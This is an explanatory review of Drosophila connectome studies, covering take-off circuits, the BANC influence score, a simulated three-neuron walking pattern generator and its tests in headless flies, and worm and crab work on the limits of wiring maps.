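The maps add several cells to this short path. Azevedo, Lesser and colleagues found that in the female cord, GFC2 interneurons, which the giant fibre excites electrically, connect to motor neurons for the jump and the wings. They also proposed that another type, GFC4, bends the legs after take-off. Cheong and colleagues later found the same connections in the male and added two more types that could bend the legs. Some GFC2 cells connect strongly to the motor neurons, while others act mainly through other interneurons. The giant fibre may therefore start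 the jump directly and organise slower movements through longer routes.

The giant fibre's axon also receives more than 4,000 synapses from neurons within the cord. Among its strongest inputs, all those whose transmitter could be predicted confidently seem to be inhibitory. Earlier work had suggested that the type of take-off depends only on timing, and that the fly makes the quick jump if the giant fibre fires before the neurons for the slower take-off. The synapses on the giant fibre's axon suggest that the cord could also block a command the brain has already sent, but an experiment would be needed to show whether it ever does.

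For the slower take-off, several descending neurons that respond to approaching objects connect to the same few ascending neurons. Each ascending neuron reaches a different set of motor neurons, such as those for raising the wings or jumping. This could explain why activating any one of several descending neurons can produce the full sequence, while silencing one often makes little difference. It is less clear what puts the movements in order. The brain could activate different descending neurons one after another, or circuits in the cord could use signals from the wings and legs to start each step. The wiring fits the second possibility somewhat better, because most of the descending neurons reach the muscles for several steps, and sensory neurons connect to the same circuits.

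In this analysis, the team relied on a behavioural experiment to decide whether some connections excite or inhibit. Three types of interneuron on the route to the jump muscle probably release glutamate, which the team treated as inhibitory in the leg circuits. But activating a descending neuron that connects to two of the three types makes flies jump, so they argued that glutamate excites here, and they may well be right.

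### A score for every pair of neurons

Following routes by hand is slow, and it invites people to pick the routes they find interesting. The team behind BANC, the joint map of a female's brain and cord, wanted one number for how strongly any neuron could affect any other. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, they call this number influence and calculate it from a simple model of activity:

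$$\tau\frac{dr}{dt} = -r + Wr + s$$

Here $r$ lists the activity of every neuron, $s$ is a constant stimulus (1 for the source neuron and 0 for all the others), and $\tau$ sets how quickly activity changes. $W$ contains the weights. If neuron *j* makes $c_{ij}$ synapses onto neuron *i*, the weight is the fraction of *i*'s total input that comes from *j*:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_k c_{ik}}$$

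After a long time the activity stops changing, so the left side of the first equation is zero. Solving for $r$ gives

$$r_\infty = (I-W)^{-1}s = s + Ws + W^2s + W^3s + \dots$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The term $Ws$ is the effect over one connection, $W^2s$ the effect over two, and so on, so the result adds up every route from the source to the target. (Researchers do a similar sum on attribution graphs, which trace influences inside a language model.) In a network with loops, the sum has a finite value only if signals die away as they go round. The team made sure of this by multiplying all the weights by a common factor that set the largest eigenvalue of $W$ to 0.99.

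Activity shrinks at every step, so they took its logarithm and added 24, which makes nearly all the scores positive:

$$\text{adjusted influence} = \log(r) + 24$$

Suppose neuron A connects to B, and B to C. A makes 40 of B's 200 input synapses, so that connection has a weight of 0.2. B makes 50 of C's 500, which gives a weight of 0.1. With a stimulus of 1 at A, the activity is 0.2 at B and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 at C. With natural logarithms, A's adjusted influence is 22.4 on B and 20.1 on C. (A chain has no loops, so there is no eigenvalue to adjust.) If A also makes five synapses directly onto C, they add 5/500 = 0.01 to C's activity, and A's adjusted influence on C rises to 20.5. With four direct synapses it would stay at 20.1, because the team ignored connections with fewer than five.

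Now suppose B inhibits C. The indirect route contributes −0.02 and the direct one +0.01, so stimulating A should make C *less* active. The score is still 20.5, because the method treats every weight as positive. The team accepts this because they don't know the sign of every connection, and because inhibiting an inhibitory cell can start a movement. So a high score means that A is well placed to affect C, but it doesn't show whether A would make C more or less active. The team writes that the scores "do not demonstrate functional connections, and they are no substitute for experiments."

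The BANC team calculated the scores on a laptop for every pair among about 156,000 neurons, or some 24 billion pairs. The most common score was 20 for directly connected pairs and 5 for the rest. With natural logarithms, 20 corresponds to an activity of about 0.02 and 5 to about six billionths, so most pairs of neurons hardly affect each other in this model. The scores agreed closely with an earlier measure of how many steps separate two cells ($R^2 = 0.94$). The team describes its score as an efficient way to estimate this distance, so the name "influence" overstates what it measures.

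### Local loops, and regions that supervise

The team first compared sensors with motor neurons, hormone-releasing cells and neurons that control internal organs, together called effector neurons. Across 14 body parts, effector neurons generally scored highest with sensors in the same part. Motor neurons of the pharynx, for instance, scored highest with sensors in the pharynx. When the muscles move, they change what those sensors detect, which closes a feedback loop. Weaker connections link related parts. Sensors in the crop, where food collects, could therefore slow the pharynx when the crop fills too quickly.

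Sensory and motor neurons for one body part often branch in the same region, so short routes between them are not very surprising. The test compared sensors only with one another, so it doesn't show that sensors matter more than commands from the brain. But it found this arrangement almost throughout the body, whereas earlier studies had found it in particular places.

Ascending and descending neurons link these loops. The team grouped these neurons into 17 clusters by their direct connections. They associated 13 clusters with behaviours such as walking, feeding, grooming and steering in flight, and the other four with senses such as touch. The method mostly placed neurons with known roles near others with similar roles, but only 9.3% of the total had known roles, so most of the labels are informed guesses. It also put the giant fibre, perhaps the best understood descending neuron in the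 fly, in a cluster for taste and touch. The team attributed this to false synapses and image artefacts around the unusually large cell, and moved it and two related types to the threat-response cluster by hand.

The BANC team then divided some 50,000 neurons of the brain and cord into 13 networks. Ten had above-median influence on at least one group of effector neurons. The other three were the network around the central complex, which handles navigation, and the left and right olfactory networks, which contain most of the mushroom body, a centre for learning about odours. The outputs of these two centres have high influence scores on only a few ascending and descending neurons, mainly ones for walking and steering. The team concludes that the two centres supervise certain actions, and that most behaviour can run without them.

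The team compares this with robots in which each module handles one behaviour and higher modules can override lower ones. The scores alone don't show whether a region supervises others or is just many steps from the muscles, but the team also cites experiments in which disrupting these centres had limited and specific effects. They also chose the number of networks, settling on 13 because it gave a level of detail that suited the analysis.

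### Which findings needed nearly every neuron

Much of the work on take-off did not need a complete map. Azevedo, Lesser and colleagues used a map of the cord with only some of its cells proofread, which was enough because they could trace outwards from the giant fibre.

Claims about which influences are strongest or weakest need a more complete wiring diagram. To say that a muscle's nearest sensors influence it most, the team had to compare them with sensors from the rest of the body, which also required the interneurons in between. The finding that the navigation centre has little influence is even more sensitive to gaps, because any missing neuron could be part of a route from it. The lists of cells are also complete enough to compare totals. The fly has 1,316 descending neurons but only 1,031 effector neurons, which counts against the idea that the brain sends a few simple commands and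 leaves the details to the cord.

Other findings required a map of the brain and cord from the same animal. Before BANC, researchers had matched only a minority of the neurons that cross the neck between separate brain and cord maps. They knew that brain cells called PFL1 compare the fly's heading with its goal, but couldn't fully identify the descending neurons that these cells connect to. With the joint map, they could follow the route into the cord and found that these descending neurons are probably for steering in flight.

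BANC's low connection completeness of 18% also makes the scores less reliable, because they leave out any connection with fewer than five synapses in the map. If synapses go missing independently, a connection with 20 detected synapses is left out about 70% of the time, and one with 50 about 4% of the time. Averages over hundreds of sensory and motor neurons are probably still reliable, but a low score between two particular neurons may reflect a gap in the map.

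## Finding the walking circuit by simulation and stimulation

The influence scores come from a model in which activity settles at a constant level. Walking requires activity that rises and falls several times a second, so we can use the scores to find cells that could affect a leg, but not to explain what makes it step.

Cats, crayfish and locusts keep producing rhythmic motor activity after experimenters cut the nerves that carry sensory signals from the body. Physiologists concluded that the spinal or nerve cord contains central pattern generators (CPGs), circuits that produce a rhythm without rhythmic input. They worked out several, including the ones that drive the leech's heartbeat, but nobody had identified the one for walking in any animal. John Tuthill of the University of Washington complains in The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026) that in textbooks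 "people just draw a circle and write CPG in it".

Tuthill suggested to his colleague Bingni Brunton that they simulate the fly's nerve cord directly from its wiring. Brunton told him it was a terrible idea and would never work, but they did it anyway. *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, by Pugliese, Chou and colleagues, describes the result, a candidate circuit of three neurons for each leg. The preprint came out in 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in October 2026.

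### A simulation of the front legs

In the preprint, the team started with the 144 motor neurons of the front legs in MANC, the male map. They added 3,142 neurons in the cord that connect to those motor neurons, and 1,318 descending neurons. The 4,604 cells, about a fifth of the map, share 3,780,908 recorded synapses. Each neuron $i$ has a firing rate $r_i$, which changes according to

$$\tau_i\frac{dr_i}{dt} = -r_i + \left[r_i^{\max}\tanh\left(\frac{a_i}{r_i^{\max}}\Big(I_i + b\sum_j w_{ij}r_j - \theta_i\Big)\right)\right]_+$$

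The weight $w_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. It is positive if the software predicts that *j* releases acetylcholine, and negative if it predicts GABA or glutamate. $I_i$ is any external stimulus, and $b$ is a constant that puts synaptic input on the same scale as the stimulus. If the total input is below the threshold $\theta_i$, the bracket sets the negative result to zero and the neuron falls silent. Above the threshold, the rate rises with slope $a_i$ (the gain) and levels off at $r_i^{\max}$. The time constant $\tau_i$ sets how quickly the neuron responds.

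The team found that firing rates mostly stayed on the nearly straight part of this curve, so each model neuron is similar to a unit in a simple artificial network. The main differences are that it takes time to respond and its signals can travel in loops.

A connectome does not include a neuron's gain, threshold, maximum firing rate or time constant, so a simulation of 4,604 neurons has 18,416 unknown parameters. Pugliese and colleagues drew new random values for every run and looked for results that recurred across runs.

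The random values did not vary much, though. Time constants averaged 20 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 2, and the gain varied by about 10% and the threshold by 8% before a correction for cell size. The team chose these ranges partly from recordings of fly neurons and partly by searching for settings in which a simple test connection passed on activity and then went quiet. The correction made larger neurons harder to excite, as they are in real flies, and the team reports that it was critical to the results. The repeated runs therefore test small departures from one plausible setting. We can learn little from them about neurons that behave quite differently, such as cells that fire in bursts by themselves, which some known CPGs depend on but the model does not include.

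### Which descending neurons produce a rhythm

The team then stimulated 933 excitatory descending neurons one at a time. For each neuron, they applied a steady input and ran a one-second simulation with 16 different draws of the cell parameters. If fewer than five or more than 500 neurons in the whole network became active, the program adjusted the input strength and reran the simulation, up to ten times.

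To measure rhythm, they compared each active motor neuron's firing with copies of itself shifted in time. A repeating signal matches its copy when the shift equals one period. They divided the strength of the match by that of a sine wave with the same frequency, then averaged over the active motor neurons. A score of 1 means a perfect rhythm and 0 means none. The measure ignores which muscles are active and in what order, and they call it quite permissive.

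For 184 of the 933 neurons, no run gave usable activity. Of the remaining 749, 455 scored zero and only 37 scored above 0.5. The left and right DNg100 neurons scored highest, both at about 0.98. Other researchers had already shown that activating DNg100 makes even headless flies walk, so this ranking is encouraging. The four DNb08 neurons, whose function nobody had studied, scored between 0.80 and 0.96.

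The screen also missed some neurons that can drive walking. According to The Transmitter, experimenters have made headless flies walk by activating DNg97 or MDN, which drives backward walking. In the simulation, the two DNg97 cells scored 0.04 and 0.26, and the four MDN cells scored 0, 0, 0.32 and 0.43. A cut-off of 0.5 would have excluded both types. This may be because the team stimulated single cells, while the experiments activate all the cells of a type together, or because the model includes only the front legs. A low score is therefore not good evidence that a descending neuron has nothing to do with walking.

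The low score of a third neuron type, DNp09 (also called P9), may be correct. Both P9 cells scored zero, although activating them in an intact fly makes it walk forwards and turn. Sapkal, Mancini and colleagues (2024), in *Neural circuit mechanisms underlying context-specific halting in Drosophila*, found that this response disappears in headless flies, and concluded that P9 needs to recruit other descending neurons in the head. Activating MDN still makes headless flies walk backwards. A simulation of the cord should therefore reproduce the MDN result but not the P9 one.

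### How much the rhythm depends on the map

The team ran the network 1,024 times with DNg100 as the input, and nearly every run produced rhythmic firing in some leg motor neurons. They then changed every weight by a random percentage, without adding connections or reversing any signs. The rhythm persisted when the standard deviation of these changes was 10%. With larger changes, fewer motor neurons became active and many simulations became unstable.

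The team points out that 10% is close to the estimated uncertainty in synapse counts. But incomplete tracing also adds error. If the map contains a random sample of about 35% of front-leg links, the sampling error would be about 10% for a connection with 65 recorded synapses and about 20% for one with 17. The test therefore covers strong connections better than weak ones.

The team ran a better test in a second animal by building a similar network for the left front leg from FANC, the female map. DNg100 produced a rhythm there too, with similar scores. It recruited between six and nine motor neurons in most female runs and only two to five in the male. This difference may be partly because many of the male's leg motor neurons had degenerated.

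The female result depends on the male map for whether four cells excite or inhibit their partners, and one of them is E2, among the two most important cells in the circuit. FANC has no automatic transmitter predictions, so the team inferred each cell's effect from its hemilineage, the developmental family it comes from. For these four cells, FANC's annotations pointed to families that release glutamate, which would have made the cells inhibitory. The corresponding cells in MANC had no settled family, and the software predicted acetylcholine for them with a probability above 0.81, so the team made all four excitatory in the female network as well. The choice is reasonable, but the two maps don't give independent evidence that E2 excites its partners. If the male prediction for E2 is wrong, both simulations have the same mistake.

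### Pruning the network to three neurons

Each DNg100 neuron connects to more than 1,400 cells in the cord, and many of those connect to one another in loops. Following the paths by hand would not easily reveal which cells make the rhythm. Pugliese and colleagues instead had a program delete neurons until the rhythm was about to fail:

1. Draw one set of cell parameters, keep it fixed, and stimulate DNg100.
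2. Delete every neuron that stays silent.
3. Pick one of the remaining interneurons and silence it. The less active a neuron is, the more likely the program is to pick it.
4. Run the simulation again and score the rhythm in the motor neurons.
5. If the score is still at least 0.5, delete the silenced neuron for good, along with any others that have now gone quiet. If the score is lower, put the neuron back.
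6. Repeat from step 3 until the program can't delete any single neuron without losing the rhythm.

The program never deletes the leg motor neurons, because the team uses them to measure the result. The team repeated the whole procedure 1,024 times for each combination of map and descending neuron in the table. E1, E2, I1 and so on are the team's nicknames for excitatory (E) and inhibitory (I) interneurons.

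| Map and stimulated neuron | Most common final circuit | Share of runs | Cells whose loss also stops or badly weakens the rhythm in the full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, DNg100 | E1, E2, I1 | 62.1% | E1, E2 |
| Female, DNg100 | E1, E2, E3, I2 | 70.4% | E1, E2 |
| Male, DNb08 | E1, E2, E4, E5, I2 | 45.4% | E1, E2, E4, E5 |

In the male, another 102 runs ended with E1, E2 and I2, which are the same two excitatory cells with a different inhibitory cell. Most of the remaining runs ended with circuits of four or five cells, and nearly all of these circuits contained E1 and E2.

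The last column comes from a separate test in which the team silenced one neuron at a time in the *full* network. Silencing either E1 or E2 abolished the rhythm, but silencing I1 in the male did not, because other inhibitory neurons with similar connections took over. So I1 is necessary in the three-neuron circuit, where it supplies all the inhibition, but not in the full simulated cord. Someone who read only the list of surviving cells could easily miss this difference. The same problem arises when researchers prune an artificial network to find the circuit behind a behaviour.

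The cells in the final circuit are more surprising than its shape. According to the paper, two excitatory neurons and one inhibitory neuron make a minimal rhythm generator for simple model neurons that don't excite themselves, so a program that deletes everything it can will tend towards a circuit of about this size. The program could have ended with different excitatory cells, but it repeatedly kept the same two out of thousands, in two animals. Each leg region in both maps also has its own E1, E2 and I1, as one would expect if every leg had its own pattern generator.

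### Why three neurons can keep time

DNg100 excites E1, E1 excites E2, and E2 excites I1, which then inhibits both E1 and E2. As they fall silent, I1 loses its input and also stops firing, so E1 can respond to DNg100 again. This cycle produces a rhythm without DNg100 needing to fire rhythmically.

In the male map, DNg100 makes 187 synapses onto E1 and none onto the other two. The weights among the three interneurons are

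$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0 & 19 & -531\\ 539 & 0 & -172\\ 17 & 71 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows are the receiving cells and the columns are the sending cells, both in the order E1, E2, I1. For example, the 539 in the second row is the number of synapses from E1 to E2.

A simplified calculation shows how this matrix produces a rhythm. Suppose that all three cells have the same gain $g$ (including the scaling constant) and the same time constant $\tau$, and that they stay on the straight part of the curve. A small disturbance $x$ around the steady state then follows

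$$\tau\frac{dx}{dt} = (gW - 1)\,x$$

Its behaviour depends on the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $W$, which solve

$$\lambda^3 + 10{,}998\,\lambda + 20{,}376{,}395 = 0$$

The solutions are about −260 and 130 ± 248*i*. The first belongs to a disturbance that simply dies away. The complex pair belongs to one that oscillates, and it grows if $130g$ is greater than 1 and shrinks if it is less. Exactly at the boundary, where $g = 1/130$, the frequency is

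$$f = \frac{248}{130}\times\frac{1}{2\pi\tau} \approx 15 \text{ Hz}$$

for a time constant of 20 milliseconds. Pugliese and colleagues calculated about 14 Hz with gains that depend on each cell's size. The fastest walking flies take about 15 steps a second and slow ones about seven.

The match with real walking looks impressive, and the authors call it unexpected, but the synapse counts contribute surprisingly little to it. Suppose that only the three strongest links in the loop remain: E1 to E2, E2 to I1, and I1 back to E1. The team tried this and the circuit still oscillated. Each cell's response lags behind its input, and the inhibitory link turns the signal upside down, which amounts to a delay of half a cycle. For the signal to arrive back in step with itself, the three lags have to make up the other half, or a sixth of a cycle each. A cell with time constant $\tau$ lags by a sixth of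 a cycle when

$$2\pi f\tau = \sqrt{3}$$

which gives 13.8 Hz. The weights don't appear in this formula. They affect how much gain the loop needs to keep going, but in this simplified version the frequency depends only on the time constant, which the team took from published ranges. In their full simulations, too, the frequency was inversely proportional to the time constant, while the rhythmicity score hardly changed when the average time constant went from 10 to 35 milliseconds.

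By the same reasoning, two cells are not enough to sustain the rhythm. Each would have to lag by a quarter of a cycle, and a cell of this kind can get close to that lag but never reach it, so the rhythm fades. The excitatory cell could compensate by exciting itself, as in a two-neuron circuit that Shun'ichi Amari studied in the 1970s, but fly neurons rarely form synapses onto themselves. A longer loop gives a slower rhythm. With equal gains and the same time constant, the weights of the four-neuron female circuit give about 10 Hz.

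The paper's eigenvalues describe how activity changes over one small time step, which the preprint gives as 0.01 milliseconds. The reported values only produce 14 Hz if the step is 1 millisecond, so the shorter step is probably a typo. The values also describe a rhythm that fades over several cycles, because the team multiplied all the gains by 0.75 to allow for the flattening of the response curve. With a factor a little above 0.9, the rhythm would sustain itself, and with the full gains it would grow until the cells hit their thresholds. The team's simulations of the complete equation do produce a lasting rhythm. So does a version of the circuit with spiking neurons, which uses settings from an earlier brain model without any tuning.

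### Tests in headless flies

Pugliese and colleagues tested two predictions with optogenetics, a technique that gives chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein so that a laser can switch them on. They removed the flies' heads, which left the nerve cord without any other commands from the brain, and tracked the legs with six high-speed cameras.

In the simulated network, a stronger input to DNg100 produced a faster rhythm. The team shone three intensities of light on seven headless flies standing on a floating ball. The flies walked faster under brighter light. The left front leg stepped more often at the medium and high intensities than at the low one, with no clear difference between medium and high. These results agree with the simulation's prediction, though the same prediction would be a natural guess for any neuron that drives walking.

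The test of DNb08 is more informative because the team's only evidence of what these neurons do came from the simulation. When they activated DNb08 in ten headless flies, the front and middle legs moved rhythmically. The flies waved their legs rather than walking, much as an insect does when it loses contact with the ground and searches for a foothold. The movements were more reliable after the team removed the ball. The simulation correctly predicted that DNb08 produces a rhythm, but it could not have shown what the rhythm was for, because the score measures only repetition.

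Besides the six DNg100 and DNb08 cells, another 31 descending neurons are candidates because they scored above 0.5, and it would be useful to know how many of them move a real fly's legs. Four belong to DNg12, a type involved in grooming, which is also rhythmic. But DNg12 cells scored anywhere from 0 to 0.91, so the simulation does not give consistent results even for cells of the same type.

Neither experiment targeted E1, E2 or I1. The experiments confirmed the team's predictions about the neurons that carry commands into the cord, but many circuits inside the cord could have produced the same movements. To test the three-neuron circuit, experimenters would have to silence these neurons in a living fly, and when the preprint appeared nobody had the genetic lines needed to target them. Such a test could disprove the prediction that silencing E1 or E2 should stop the leg rhythm that DNg100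 produces, while silencing I1 alone should not.

### What the simulated legs cannot do

The simulation produced a rhythm but not walking. Its best result within a leg was that the motor neurons for two opposing muscles, one that swings the leg forward and one that pulls it back, fired at a consistent offset, much as they do in other walking insects. But the motor neurons for other muscles that probably matter for walking, including the main muscles that flex the tibia, were silent or had no rhythm.

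The two front legs were not coordinated either. When the team stimulated both DNg100 neurons, each leg had a rhythm, but there was no fixed timing between the two. The network contains several neurons that connect the left and right circuits, but they were not enough to coordinate the legs. Insects usually walk with a tripod gait, in which three legs are on the ground while the other three swing. Under DNg100 stimulation, real headless flies mostly used a different coordinated gait that keeps four legs on the ground, so something in the cord, the legs or the contact with the ball must coordinate their steps.

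The three-neuron circuit also lost the speed control that the team had confirmed in flies. A stronger input to DNg100 sped up the full network but left the frequency of the small circuit unchanged. This may be because, in the simplified calculation, a stronger steady input to a nearly linear circuit makes the oscillation larger, not faster. In the full network, a stronger input can also activate more neurons and so change which loops are active. The pruning program could remove those neurons because it only had to preserve a rhythm at one input strength. The team suggests looking for larger circuits that also preserve speed control, which would require changing what the program has to preserve.

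Some of these failures may come from the missing body. Real legs push against the ground, and sensors in them send signals back to the cord. The paper proposes connecting the simulated cord to a simulated fly, and a group at the Janelia Research Campus has since built such a model. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports on a talk about it by Mason McGill at the 2026 meeting of the Society for Neuroscience. The group reconstructed a fly's body from high-resolution images, connected each of its 96 leg muscles to the correct motor neurons, and did the same for thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they instructed the digital fly to walk left or right, a group of descending neurons showed activity patterns similar to those in living flies. Activating these neurons while the fly walked forwards made it turn.

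This goes well beyond a rhythm in a few motor neurons. It is harder to say how much of it comes from the wiring, because the model combines the connectome with machine learning. Pugliese and colleagues' simulation does much less, but they didn't train it to do anything.

### A second circuit, found by tracing

An independent group that includes Salil Bidaye of the Max Planck Florida Institute for Neuroscience started from behaviour. In *Central versus peripheral neural control of a coordinated walking pattern in Drosophila*, Sapkal and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the rhythm generated by the nerve cord from the rhythm that depends on feedback from the legs. They activated DNg100, DNg97 and MDN in headless flies on normal ground, on a slippery surface and in the air, and in flies whose legs they had cut off halfway along the femur. Activating each of the three neuron types produced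 walking movements in every condition, and the flies with cut legs moved what remained of them.

Sapkal and colleagues conclude that each leg has its own pattern generator, with a natural period that appears when the leg sends less feedback. This supports the general picture from the simulation. They also found that feedback contributes to much of what the simulation lacks. Signals about the load on a leg helped coordinate its joints within a step, and, according to The Transmitter, flies under DNg97 or MDN stimulation needed signals from their legs to coordinate all six legs. Activating several types of descending neuron together made the flies walk faster, so speed can be controlled this way as well as by driving DNg100 harder.

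The group then used these results to narrow a search of the connectome. They traced the connections of descending neurons that drive forward walking, backward walking and stopping, and looked for cells where the paths meet. They found five neurons that connect directly to the leg motor neurons and recur in every leg. Only one of them is in the three-neuron circuit, and two are in the five-neuron circuit that Pugliese and colleagues found for DNb08. A single shared neuron is weak agreement between circuits of three and five cells, although Bidaye called it "really encouraging".

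Neither group knows exactly why the circuits differ, but both point to their methods as a possible reason. Bidaye thinks the simulation is incomplete, because it has no left-right coordination and only some of its motor neurons oscillate strongly. Ronald Calabrese of Emory University, who worked on neither study, says the tracing may have missed cells because it considered only direct connections from the descending neurons. This limitation is serious because the simulated rhythm stops without E2, which receives no recorded synapses from DNg100 in the male map.

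The two groups also searched for different cells. Pugliese and colleagues kept the cells needed to produce a rhythm under one command, so their program discarded any neuron that others could replace. Sapkal and colleagues looked for cells that several commands share, which could start, stop or shape a rhythm without generating it. Both groups could therefore be right about most of their neurons without having found the whole pattern generator or its boundary.

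The traced circuit could explain how the left and right legs take turns, which they don't do in the simulation. It connects to commissural neurons, which cross from one side of the cord to the other and inhibit the matching circuit there. In *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output*, most of the connections between legs were excitatory, but a few well-placed inhibitory cells could still matter more than many others.

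Rune Berg of the University of Copenhagen was also surprised that the three-neuron circuit lacks the pairing in the traditional "half-centre" model, where two groups of neurons inhibit each other and take turns being active. The fly does have this kind of wiring between the inhibitory neurons for opposing leg muscles. *Inhibitory circuits control leg movements during Drosophila grooming* describes it in cells called 13A neurons, which receive signals from sensors that report the leg's position. A 13A neuron also took part in about 15% of the pruned circuits for DNg100 in the male. It may be that a loop like E1, E2 and I1 sets the pace, while pairs of inhibitory cells divide each cycle between opposing muscles. The pruning test didn't require such pairs, since a circuit could pass with a single motor neuron firing at regular intervals.

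## What a complete wiring map leaves undetermined

The simulation of the fly's walking circuit needed four numbers per neuron that are not in the wiring map. Biologists have argued for decades about how much such numbers matter, because they have long had wiring maps of two much smaller systems, the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and the thirty or so neurons that control a crab's stomach.

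### How signals travel in the worm

The worm's 1986 map contains about 7,000 synapses, according to *DevoTG* (2026), including the gap junctions that the fly maps leave out. It left out much of the wiring among neurons in the worm's ventral cord, and *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* criticises earlier attempts to fill in the missing wiring by assuming that a few traced neurons were typical of the rest. Later teams refined the map and added maps of more worms.

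Randi, Sharma and colleagues at Princeton tested how well this anatomy predicts the way signals spread (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and also glow when active. They held 113 worms still, activated one neuron every 30 seconds with a spot of laser light, and recorded the other neurons in the head. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these, or 6%, activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second.

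A simulation took connection strengths from synapse counts, signs from gene expression, and timing from common assumptions. Neuron pairs with a strong predicted response tended to have a stronger measured one. Over all pairs, though, $R^2$ was below zero, so predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Many pairs with a direct synapse showed no response, and some pairs with no strong route between them responded clearly.

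Wrong signs and strengths account for some of the mismatch. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY with a neuropeptide, a small protein that acts as a signal. When Randi and colleagues fitted the signs and strengths to their own recordings, without adding any connections, the anatomical prediction matched the recordings better but still poorly. They then repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that can't properly release neuropeptides and similar chemicals. The mutants' responses were closer to the anatomical prediction, and 53 pairs that responded in normal worms did not in the mutants. The team concluded that some signals spread through the fluid between cells, sometimes within a second, and so don't appear in any wiring diagram.

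*Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* gives a much more favourable result for the wiring. Its model is a set of linear equations in which one neuron can affect another only if the map shows a synapse between them. After being fitted to recordings of this kind, the model predicted responses in worms left out of the fitting 92% as well as the responses' reproducibility would allow. Models with shuffled wiring did much worse, and adding extra connections didn't help.

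The two results are compatible on the usefulness of the map. Randi and colleagues showed that anatomy predicts activity badly when cell properties are assumed, and the later model shows that it can predict activity well when those properties are fitted. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) also supports this, combining the worm's wiring with measured cell properties to produce realistic switching between forward and backward crawling.

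They do disagree about signals outside the wiring. The linear model explains responses between unconnected neurons as signals that pass through several cells, but a fitted model could find such a route whether or not the real signal took it. The mutants are more direct evidence, but they aren't conclusive, because neuropeptides can also change how well ordinary synapses work. A response that disappears in a mutant may therefore still have travelled through the wiring. The engineered worms also crawled at about a seventh of the normal speed, and their signalling may be unusual in other ways.

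### One rhythm from many sets of numbers

The crab's stomach neurons produce steady rhythms even in a dish, and physiologists worked out most of their connections decades ago. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated a three-cell version of the circuit for one of these rhythms, in which the cells fire in a fixed order. They kept the wiring the same and tried more than 20 million combinations of cell properties and synapse strengths. About 450,000 produced a rhythm within the range measured in real animals. Some of these had nearly identical output but very different strengths for the same synapse, or different ion channels in the same cell.

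The wiring and the rhythm together don't determine the cell properties. The rhythm of the fly's walking circuit survives many random draws of these properties, so it probably doesn't depend on their exact values. This also makes the rhythm poor evidence that any particular draw is correct.

In a 2013 commentary, Cori Bargmann and Eve Marder pointed out that one wiring diagram can support several patterns of activity. In the crab, neuromodulators change how easily cells fire and how strong their synapses are, and a neuron can switch from one rhythm to another without any change in its connections. They argued that a connectome is necessary but not sufficient for understanding a circuit. Marder is still cautious about the fly maps, and told The Transmitter that without the electrical connections, researchers will miss many parallel pathways.

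### Simple models that made good predictions

A simulation built from a fly map can be useful even with guessed cell properties, which is surprising given the worm and the crab. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly's brain using more than 125,000 neurons with identical properties, and experiments confirmed most of the model's predictions about which neurons drive feeding and grooming. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, calls this the "YOLO" approach.

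The equations for each neuron, as Minnick and colleagues restate them, are

$$\tau_m\frac{dv}{dt} = v_0 - v + g, \qquad \tau_s\frac{dg}{dt} = -g$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's voltage, $v_0$ its resting value of −52 millivolts, and $g$ the input from its synapses. The time constants are $\tau_m = 20$ and $\tau_s = 5$ milliseconds. The neuron fires when $v$ passes −45 millivolts. A spike in one neuron changes $g$ in the next by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between them, upwards if excitatory and downwards if inhibitory. Shiu and colleagues chose 0.275 millivolts so that sugar-sensing neurons activated the motor neuron that extends the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, and found that changing it by 30% made little difference. They took every other number from earlier models and recordings.

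These numbers determine how many synapses it takes to make a neuron fire. After a single spike through $n$ excitatory synapses, the voltage rises by

$$\frac{0.275\,n}{3}\left(e^{-t/20} - e^{-t/5}\right)$$

with $t$ in milliseconds. This peaks after about 9 milliseconds at $0.043\,n$ millivolts. A resting neuron needs 7 millivolts, so one spike has to arrive through about 160 synapses to trigger another. Weaker connections work only if several spikes arrive close together. This explains why the giant fibre could not activate the jump motor neuron through 13 synapses in Minnick and colleagues' simulation. The connection that they added by hand began to work at the equivalent of 104 synapses on each side, and passed on every spike at 208.

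Minnick and colleagues used the same settings for the whole brain and nerve cord and tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, setting the criteria for success beforehand. Seven pathways passed, and these stopped working when the team shuffled the wiring. A pathway to an identified neuron generally worked if it supplied at least 2% of that neuron's input and failed if it supplied less than 0.1%.

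Two of the seven passes are doubtful because the criterion counted a change in the wrong direction as a pass. In a living fly, DNa02 shortens the strides on its own side, so the fly turns toward that side. In the model, activating DNa02 increased the activity of the leg motor neurons on its own side, which would turn the simulated fly away from that side. The model's neurons are silent without a stimulus, so DNa02 had no activity to reduce. When the team gave every neuron random background input, DNa02 reduced activity on its own side, but by slightly less than their criterion required.

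The model's odour circuit behaved less like the real fly's. In living flies, an odour activates 5% to 10% of the odour-learning Kenyon cells. In the model it activated 68%, and nearly as many kept firing after the odour input stopped. A loop that included one class of excitatory neurons caused this. Reducing the strength of those neurons' synapses to 15% lowered the share of active Kenyon cells to about 7% for a typical odour. So the map contained the right cells and connections, but treating all synapses as equally strong gave the wrong activity.

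### Adding a task or a few recordings

In the same year as Shiu's model, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues instead used training to estimate the unknown properties. They built a network from the connections between 64 types of neuron in the fly's motion-vision pathway and trained it to detect movement in short films. Training could adjust cell properties and synapse strengths but couldn't add connections. The Transmitter reports that activity in 50 models made this way agreed almost entirely with results from 26 studies of living flies. The T4 and T5 cells in the models detected motion, as they do in flies, although the team had not trained the models on recordings of neural activity.

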